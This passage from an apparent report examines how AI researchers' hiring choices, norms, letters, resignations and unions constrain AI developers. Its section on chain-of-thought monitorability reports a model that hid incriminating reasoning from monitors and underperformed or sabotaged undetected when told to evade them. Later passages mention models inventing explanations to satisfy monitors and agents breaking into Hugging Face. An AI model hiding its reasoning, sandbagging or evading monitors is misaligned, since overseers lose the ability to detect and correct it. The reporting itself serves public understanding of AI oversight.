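Mandatory incident reports and embedded evaluators would make some conduct more visible, moving it from the bottom of the table towards the top. Bystanders would still have no business to withdraw, so the findings would matter mainly to governments and to customers who already care. Researchers inside the company are better placed than governments or customers to check its risk-taking, because they often know about a skipped test on the day it happens and a developer's reputation among researchers affects whom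 it can hire.

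## Scarce researchers and their professional norms

Researchers can restrain AI companies through their choice of employer, without complaining to anyone. If enough skilled people would rather work for a careful company, a careless one must pay them more or hire less skilled staff. Economists call the extra pay a compensating differential, and it is part of the reason miners earn more than their skills alone would bring. Miners are compensated for danger to themselves, but a careless AI company mostly endangers other people, so its researchers would demand extra pay only if they cared how their work affects others.

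### What carelessness adds to the wage bill

Suppose 1,000 people can do frontier research, and 600 of them don't mind working for a careless company. If careless companies need 500 researchers, they can hire from the 600 without paying extra, however strongly the other 400 object. If they need 700, they must also hire 100 people who do mind, and the extra pay depends on how much the most reluctant of those 100 demands. The premium for carelessness therefore depends on both how scarce the skill is and how many researchers have scruples.

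The premium would not have to be enormous to matter. In the model of safety spending, a certain loss of about $2 billion was enough to move an $800 billion company to full care. That is $2 million each for 1,000 researchers, or $20 million each if only 100 are irreplaceable. Nottingham's guess is that roughly 100 people could lead research towards superintelligence.

### Workers who share the mission

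Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled workers who care about what their employer is trying to do. A project either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses the chance of success, e, at a personal cost of e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays a bonus b for it, and a worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction worth m. The worker therefore picks

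e = b + m

The employer cannot fine the worker for failure, so it chooses the bonus that maximizes (π − b)(b + m). As long as m is smaller than π, this gives

b = (π − m)/2  and  e = (π + m)/2

A motivated worker gets a smaller bonus and still works harder. In an example that measures money in units of $100 million, success is worth 0.6 units, or $60 million, to the employer.

| | Indifferent worker | Worker who shares the mission |
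|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction from success | $0 | $20m |
| Bonus | $30m | $20m |
| Chance of success | 30% | 40% |
| Employer's expected profit, before base pay | $9m | $16m |

An employer that abandons the mission loses $7 million of expected profit on each such worker, but it will still abandon the mission if carelessness saves more than that.

However, the mission in the model can be anything. A researcher who wants to build the most capable AI system in the world will accept less money from a reckless company that is likely to do so. Besley and Ghatak also found that workers and employers with the same mission tend to pair off. If all the worried researchers end up at one careful developer, that developer does better work for less money, but its rivals may pay no premium because the people they still need don't mind the risks.

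### Field evidence on pay and purpose

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran experiments with people looking for short jobs on two online marketplaces. She told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility before they said how much pay they wanted. On Elance, those people asked for 44% less than the others for the same job. The drop was smaller on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The best performers were the most willing to give up pay, which is encouraging for a careful AI developer because it competes for such people.

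For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up their own data-entry company and advertised to more than 1,100 job seekers. They randomly varied the wage and whether they described the work as socially oriented. The social description brought in 25% more applicants, about the same increase as a 36% higher wage would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and made fewer mistakes.

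These jobs were short and badly paid, and no rival was offering the applicants very high pay. Evidence from ordinary careers suggests a smaller effect. *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, by Krueger, Metzger and Wu, used Swedish employment records and found that people in more environmentally sustainable work earned roughly a tenth less.

A good cause can also make staff less careful. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired over 1,500 workers and told some of them about the company's good works. Telling them raised the number who shirked by 24%. List and Momeni suspect that people who feel they are already doing good excuse their lapses elsewhere. Researchers at a company with a noble mission might excuse themselves for skipping a tedious test in the same way.

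### Pay and movement among AI developers

In June 2025 Altman said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people got offers of that size. The New York Times reported that Meta hired one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, for about $250 million over four years. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, turned down a package that the Wall Street Journal put at up to $1.5 billion, a figure Meta disputed. Tulloch joined Meta that October.

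Meta had to pay more than its rivals, and it scores worse than OpenAI and Anthropic in the AI Safety Index. The theory of compensating differentials would predict this pattern, but Meta's models had also fallen behind, and most researchers want to work on the best model with the best colleagues. Outsiders cannot tell whether the extra pay made up for weaker models or for less care about safety.

By 2026, rising company valuations were increasing employees' pay without any new job offers. Anthropic shares worth $1 million at the March 2025 valuation were worth almost $16 million by May 2026, before accounting for dilution from shares issued in between. This gave Anthropic's staff a good financial reason to stay that year, whatever they thought of its mission.

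The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), by the venture capital firm SignalFire, used people's online profiles to estimate how many employees were still at each company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic, as the reverse. These ratios probably overstate how much people prefer Anthropic. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers and everyone was equally likely to switch, three people would go to Anthropic for every one who came back. A fast-growing company also has more vacancies. DeepMind kept nearly as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did, although it belongs to an ordinary listed company. SignalFire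 attributed much of Anthropic's advantage to its culture and the freedom it allows researchers.

Safety probably mattered more to the people who left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there until April, counted about 30 people working on the safety of future AGI systems, of whom about 16 remained by August (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). At the turnover rate SignalFire measured for OpenAI as a whole, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, but this one lost about fourteen. The two sources count differently, but the gap is too big to be ordinary turnover.

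Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He could not speak for everyone's reasons. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record.

Even in a clear case, a researcher's motives for leaving are hard to separate. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence with Sutskever, said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. For a safety researcher these are nearly the same complaint, because a company that cares about the work will provide the chips for it. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. About half a year later he moved to Thinking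 Machines.

Safety concerns therefore seem to explain a good part of the movement among safety researchers, but much less of it among everyone else. The departures don't seem to have slowed OpenAI down, since it went on to release some of the best models in the industry.

### What a competent colleague does not do

Researchers also hold one another to norms, shared views of what a competent colleague would not do. In 2018 the biologist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two babies, and other biologists condemned him within days, a year before a court convicted him. Biologists who wanted their peers' respect already knew not to do this, and nobody had to pay them more to refrain. The norm was easier to enforce because it was clear and He Jiankui announced that he had broken it.

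AI researchers have few norms of this kind about dangerous work. The closest thing to one concerns monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out.

A language model passes each word through a stack of perhaps a hundred layers, which limits how much it can work out in one pass. For a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result, reads that back in and continues. These notes, called its chain of thought, made models much more capable. They also let people and monitoring software look for signs of misbehaviour. Investigators learned much of what they know about the break-in at Hugging Face from notes that OpenAI's agents wrote.

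*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described a new and fragile opportunity to monitor AI models by reading the notes they write while reasoning. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta co-wrote the paper, signing as individuals. It distinguished tasks that a model needs notes to complete from tasks where it only tends to write them. Monitoring is more reliable when the model needs the notes, although they could still mislead.

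The paper listed several ways developers could lose this access. Training that rewards only correct answers may let the notes drift from readable English. Training a model to make its notes look harmless may teach it to leave out the incriminating parts. New designs may also let a model do so much of its reasoning internally that it no longer needs to write notes.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. They did not ask for a ban, and they thought a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in a model's behaviour. They also suggested that developers document any decision to release a model without readable reasoning.

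### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique called recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the technique lets a model do more "in its head" before it has to write anything down. Information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers more than once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times, for a total of eight layers of processing.

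The technique saves money. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, a model with 100 layers that uses each one twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. This tested the norm, because following its strictest version would have meant giving up those savings.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, found that several experts feared the precedent more than Astra itself. They worried that if OpenAI used the technique a little, its rivals might use it more, and eventually nobody could read what any model was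 thinking.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. He replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring, and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to that design.

Astral Codex Ten reconstructs the argument behind his reply, which is that safety depends on how far a model can reason before it writes something down. Developers have been extending that for years by adding layers, and nobody objected when GPT-2 had 48 or GPT-3 had 96. By this argument, if Astra goes through 180 layers of processing, it matters little whether some are repeats.

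That is a good defence of Astra, but it doesn't address the precedent. Extra layers make a model bigger and more expensive to run, which has limited depth. Repeating layers removes part of that expense. If each of the next five models were at most twice as deep as the one before, the last could still be 32 times as deep as Astra.

OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. The norm may have led to that restraint, but practical limits could also explain it. Each extra loop uses computing power that the model could otherwise use to write more notes, so a developer with a fixed budget would stop after a few loops anyway. Developers also don't yet know how to train a model to reason for long without words, because it learns from human text.

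The company's own tests showed that monitoring had become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its own notes and less likely to put incriminating information in them. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no hidden messages in the notes and found that, overall, Astra overstepped its limits less often than its predecessor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying technical report, which called the decline in monitorability "substantial". In one independent test, Astra had 8.6 times better odds of completing a reasoning task without notes than the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

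A later study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), supports part of each side's case. Pachocki and colleagues found that some design changes do help models reason without notes, but so does making the underlying model better at predicting text. Some training methods also make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

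Whether the norm held depends on which version of it one has in mind.

| Version of the norm | Did OpenAI keep to it with Astra? |
|---|---|
| Measure monitorability and publish the results | Yes |
| Weigh it when choosing a design | OpenAI says so, but outsiders cannot check |
| Never give up any of it for performance | Apparently not |

The 2025 paper contains the first two versions, and Adler's red line is closest to the third. Critics were therefore accusing OpenAI of breaking a stricter rule than the one Pachocki had signed. But the public learned about the design from a leak, and Pachocki promised details only afterwards, which fits poorly with the paper's emphasis on openness.

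Pachocki then offered his own rule at Astra's launch. He said that OpenAI would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a certain level" and would hold back scaling until it regained confidence, according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. In an essay published a few days later, "An Alien Mind", he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. These are strong statements from a chief scientist, but the one at the launch did not specify the level, so colleagues cannot tell when someone has crossed it and should be shamed.

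The quick reply to the critics suggests that the norm still has some influence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (cited above as thezvi) thinks Pachocki hurried to correct the first reports because rivals might otherwise have started a race to the bottom. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he still calls Astra's loss of monitorability alarming. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before release.

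Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the paper, all joined OpenAI, which dismissed them around the start of October 2026. They now go further than the paper and say that developers should make no change that further reduces monitorability as long as safety depends on it. Regulators have taken up the paper's weaker request for reports. The European Union's code of practice turns it into a filing to the EU's AI Office, as *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026), a legal commentary, argues that models nobody can monitor undermine accountability, so developers must not sacrifice monitorability for gains in capability.

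### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

A norm that nearly everyone in a company shares may still fail to guide what the company does, partly because large companies divide the work. Suppose ten teams contribute to a new model and each adds a 0.2% chance of disaster. Each team can honestly say that its part is fairly safe, but the model carries a risk of about 2%. Someone has to add up the risks and have the authority to act on the total. If managers keep alarming results within one small group, the other teams may not know that there are risks to add up.

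Hiring also changes a company's character. Consider a hypothetical developer with 1,000 staff, 30% of whom worry a lot about catastrophe. It doubles in size every year, and 15% of its new staff are worried. After three years the worried share has fallen to 17%, although nobody has left. In reality, worried people are also more likely to turn down the job or quit, so the share would fall faster.

Those who stay tend to defer to others. An engineer may assume that the safety team has checked, and the safety team may assume that the executives will listen. Many also accept the founders' argument for racing a less careful rival. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority and incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside a company. Plenty of people treat the work as a job and have no firm opinion about where the technology is heading.

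Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, is more hopeful. He thinks companies are scared that their staff will conclude "they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. He also thinks many employees want to do the right thing, so outside criticism reaches people who can act on it. Wiblin has a reason to be optimistic about this pressure because he is campaigning for more of it, but Anthropic's warning to investors about its reputation among employees partly supports his view.

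Surveys suggest that many researchers would be open to such criticism. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers mentioned earlier, about 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The 524 machine-learning researchers surveyed in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, but little in Facebook, now Meta.

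The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 1,000 experts in the United States in late 2024, well before the incidents of 2026. It found that 55% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, including 60% of those at universities and 39% of those at private companies. The gap may exist partly because people choose employers they trust and partly because they learn to trust the employer they have. Still, the 39% had gone to work for private companies despite their doubts, so distrust of the industry is a poor guide to whether a researcher will refuse a job in it.

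## Staff letters, resignations and organized pressure

An employee who objects to what their company is doing can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A company may never learn why a researcher left. Employees who complain tell managers what is wrong, but managers can ignore them.

Complaints carry more weight when they come from someone who could easily leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first and nobody stays to complain. Hirschman saw this in the Nigerian railways, which ran badly for years even though lorries competed with them. The customers who minded most had switched to lorries instead of pressing for better trains. A careless AI developer could likewise face little pressure from its staff if all its worried researchers moved to a rival.

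Loyalty gives people a reason to stay and argue, sometimes for too long. Hirschman described American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts, hoping to moderate it. The war continued, and their colleagues got used to their objections.

### What makes a complaint costly to ignore

A company that cares only about profit will give in to its staff when refusing would cost more. Suppose n people sign a letter, a share f of them would really leave over it, and each costs r to replace. Refusing then costs about

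n · f · r

Refusing a staff letter's demands can cost a company more when 12 senior researchers sign it than when 1,000 employees do. If 1% of the 1,000 would leave and each costs $5 million to replace, refusing costs $50 million. If half of the 12 would leave and each costs $50 million to replace, refusing costs $300 million.

Publicity adds to the pressure on a company because customers, recruits and politicians may react too. A specific demand also helps, since managers know what would satisfy the staff and outsiders can check whether the company met it. Staff have even more influence when the leadership is divided, because an executive who agrees with them can make their case in private or join them in threatening to resign. The revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023 had most of these advantages, including jobs waiting at Microsoft.

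### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The following spring, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract lapse the next year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people and for surveillance that broke international norms, but allowed other military work.

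This concession cost Google little. According to emails obtained by the news site Gizmodo, the contract was worth at least $15 million at first, and the project's budget might grow to $250 million. Even $250 million was only about 0.2% of Google's revenue that year.

Google's staff kept their company out of Maven, but the work continued because another supplier was available. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the data company Palantir took over the contract. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* notes that the military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the war with Iran.

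The weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. Lovely reports that he denied having compromised in order to keep pursuing AGI, and cited geopolitical uncertainty and the need to work with governments. Some staff objected, but the company did not restore the bans.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

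In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and in late February staff at those two companies published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

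The letter had 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI at an early stage, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the total soon passed 450 and that about half of the signatories gave their names. By May, nearly 1,000 people from Google and over 100 from OpenAI had signed, according to Lovely.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) suggested that the signatures could push the two companies to join Anthropic. Neither company did what the letter asked. OpenAI soon signed a contract that it said protected the same limits, though some analysts found large loopholes in it. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy.

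More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's. In April, about 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google still signed a classified deal, which the Pentagon confirmed in early May. The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* describes contract language under which the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions about its use, so it would have little power to enforce that intention.

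Opposition in 2026 had less support among Google's staff than in 2018, when nearly 5% of its roughly 85,000 employees signed the Maven letter. The 600 people who opposed classified work in 2026 made up 0.3% of a workforce of almost 195,000, a figure that Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* takes from Business Insider. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power.

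Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it risked losing one contract, but by the spring of 2026 it had seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing, and several competitors had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Even the employees who protested in 2018 might have lost under those conditions.

### Alex Turner's campaign and resignation

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to influence the Pentagon decision internally before he resigned. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes the 25-page proposal he wrote, with contract terms and ways to oversee military use. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior people gave it a first review, but Turner never heard back from the senior staff. Google told Business Insider that it had been receptive to his ideas.

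Turner also tried to divide Google's leadership by enlisting Dean, one of the company's earliest employees. Dean helps lead the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. He had publicly opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in 2018 had pledged not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner persuaded him to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, then asked him over lunch to threaten to leave if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms.

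Dean stayed, and Turner guesses that he never threatened to leave, though nobody outside Google knows what he told his colleagues in private. Turner thinks the threat would have stopped the deal, or at least won some binding limits. That is plausible because Dean would be hard to replace, but Google might have preferred losing him to a fight with the government.

Turner resigned on 9 June 2026 and publicly explained why in July. He had no other job and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so he did not leave for a better offer. Google kept its contract. Turner concluded that society can't rely on ethical individuals to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

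He was one of the few people known to have resigned over the deal. An employer that sees hundreds of signatures and very few departures will reasonably estimate that f, the share of signatories who would leave, is low, and will give the next petition less weight.

Another DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori, made her resignation over military contracts public in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also shared the company's employment agreement, which barred researchers for life from disparaging DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is considering changing these agreements, including those already signed. Her disclosures may therefore win staff more freedom to speak, but they have not changed the military contracts.

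### A union at DeepMind

After the petitions failed, some of DeepMind's British staff turned to trade unions. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for recognition. They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

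One Google employee told The National that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that staff might stop improving Gemini (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). In this "research strike", they would do routine updates but hold back anything likely to improve the product much. Lovely reports that they hoped to avoid detection. Secrecy would protect them from dismissal, but if managers can't distinguish a strike from slow research, they have no reason to negotiate.

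Google said in May that there had been no vote to unionize, since only existing union members had taken part (Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*). Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union official who accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

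By 1 December, Steinhorn was describing an upcoming vote among about 1,200 staff. Even if the unions win, they may not get to bargain over military contracts. DeepMind's management argues that they could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. That is close to the legal minimum, since British law requires an employer to discuss only pay, hours and holidays after compulsory recognition. Bargaining over anything else needs the company's agreement, which staff would have to win by threatening to leave or strike.

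### The right to warn

Staff could describe the harms at issue in the military disputes fairly precisely, but staff who fear a catastrophe often cannot explain their reasons without revealing confidential information. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

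"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not enforce agreements that barred criticism of it over risks. It would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. It would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

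OpenAI answered that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Shortly before the letter, it had promised to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against most former staff. No leading developer publicly adopted all four principles. The fourth was the most demanding for a company, because it would let an employee decide that internal channels had failed and publish company secrets.

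Legislators later met part of the demand. A 2025 California law protects employees responsible for managing serious AI risks when they report certain dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law also applies to companies whose staff never asked for it. Many people had campaigned for such protections, so it is hard to say how much the 13 contributed.

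### Jacob Coxon and the November warnings

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. His post, which warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, got over 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. The warning was general and included no specific demand that Anthropic could grant or refuse.

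A few days later, Amodei called for slower development and offered to admit embedded evaluators. The resignation may have hurried him. But in July he had signed a statement about slowing AI, and the break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed the industry, so he may have been preparing the proposal anyway.

On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays their claims that some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or had invented explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, staff found the systems difficult or impossible to control. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, and others feared their leaders would put profit first.

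The sources were anonymous, and Axios did not publish test results that outsiders could check. Two dozen people could also be a small minority at two large companies. Still, the worry extended beyond junior staff. Mint reported that researchers and executives disagreed over whether to continue developing the most advanced models.

Both companies responded without agreeing to halt training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that a model can be dangerous even if it stays inside the company. That is a reason to consider how developers use models internally, as well as when they release them. But neither company told the worried staff what test result or date would require it to stop.

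### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of several developers issued a joint statement on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that the world lacks the means to deliberately pace progress across all frontier developers, and asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to do so.

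More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That total does not show how many came from each company, so one developer may account for many of them. But the senior signatories came from all four companies, and included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

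The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many signatories and said they wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to check that everyone complied, rather than a pause now. Amodei and Pachocki were probably easier to persuade to sign because the request required nothing of their companies for the time being.

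The signatories' reasoning is sound if a company that slows down alone merely loses its place to a less careful rival. But a chief executive who signs may still be unwilling to hold back a profitable model, and the signature does not help outsiders judge whether he would do so. Staff can still remind him of his signature if he later opposes a rule that would slow every company equally.

### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

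OpenAI's staff had more success in a dispute about politics. In 2025 Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). The group announced that the Brockmans would give another $25 million in early 2026. It opposes rules that it thinks would "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

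Some employees saw the money as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's connection to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post on the subject for staff (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*).

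In that post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had never given money to a super PAC, that the Brockmans' donations were personal, and that no outside political group represented its views. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on the company's internal chat that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times obtained the message and reported it at the end of September.

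The staff got a public statement, and the promised $25 million did not arrive. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that supports regulation, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's withdrawal. But the money had been due by the end of March and still hadn't arrived when staff confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may already have had doubts by then, although some of the criticism may have reached him earlier.

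His concession was also limited, because he did not rule out giving again and the first $25 million stayed with Leading the Future. The group also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In October it was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Transformer found that OpenAI's post had left out Lehane's role in advising on the group's creation. OpenAI says Lehane has no current involvement.

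Some employees also backed the other side with their own money. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. According to the Center for Political Accountability (2026), people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who had both written state AI safety laws. The two sums together are less than 2% of what the Brockmans gave, so the staff's objection probably mattered more than their donations.

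### Could researchers strike over safety?

In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten proposed that AI staff who worry about safety should organize and use the tactics of the labour movement. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees. Staff would not need an official union with majority support, because American law also protects smaller groups.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. In 1959, seven non-union workers at an aluminium company walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop and were dismissed. The Supreme Court later ruled that the company had broken the law. Two researchers who jointly ask for better whistleblower protections could make a similar claim under the Act.

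Many safety demands also affect working conditions, so they might attract support from colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe. The proposal mentions the staffing of safety teams, audits and protection for people who report problems. Automated AI research is another safety issue that affects staff, because it would threaten the researchers' own jobs.

Employees who strike over a model's danger to the public may not be protected against dismissal, because workers can lose that protection when they strike for reasons unrelated to their own employment. Astral Codex Ten doubts that a court would accept the argument that a model capable of killing everyone also affects working conditions, since the harm would not fall on the workplace more than on everywhere else. A separate provision protects people who stop work because their workplace is abnormally dangerous, but it was designed for places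 such as unsafe mines.

An American employer can hire permanent replacements even for workers on a protected strike over pay or conditions, though it may have to offer the strikers later vacancies. The law usually doesn't protect workers who stay on the job and refuse only part of it, which would make DeepMind's idea of a research strike risky in the United States. It also excludes supervisors and people with real managerial power, who may include some of the most senior and influential researchers.

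Astral Codex Ten argues that scarce researchers hardly need legal protection, because a company that sacked a dozen of them would lose people worth tens of millions of dollars each and get terrible publicity. That may be true for famous scientists, but it is less reassuring for junior engineers or people whose visas depend on the job.

### Linked demands at two companies

The most original part of the proposal is coordination between staff at rival companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to use a design that makes models harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will use it first if they don't. OpenAI's staff could ask organized staff at Anthropic whether they would strike over the same design. If they would, each group could tell its managers that the other company faced the same threat of a strike.

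Suppose a company gains $0.8 billion if it alone uses the design and loses $3 billion if only its rival does. A strike costs $1 billion. Each company's results, compared with a world in which neither uses the design, are as follows.

| | The other company doesn't use it | The other company uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use it | $0 | –$3bn |
| Use it, and staff keep working | +$0.8bn | $0 |
| Use it, and staff strike | –$0.2bn | –$1bn |

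Without strikes, each company does better by using the design, whatever the other does. If only OpenAI's staff threaten to strike, Anthropic will still use the design, so OpenAI will too, because a $1 billion strike would cost it less than falling behind. If staff at both companies threaten to strike, neither company gains by using the design as long as the other doesn't use it. Linked demands can therefore work even when the same strike at only one company would not.

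These strike threats can easily fail. If Meta or a Chinese developer uses the design, both companies may again lose more by holding back than from a strike. For the threats to work, each company must also believe that the other's staff would strike.

Antitrust law could be another obstacle, since companies that agree not to improve a product may be violating it. American unions have an exemption that gives them more freedom to coordinate, but in 1965 the Supreme Court held that a union can lose it by agreeing with some employers to impose terms on others. Astral Codex Ten accepts that its example may be borderline legal, especially if it looks like a disguised deal between Altman and Amodei. It adds that a court case might not end before AGI arrives. The employees would bear the risk of relying on that.

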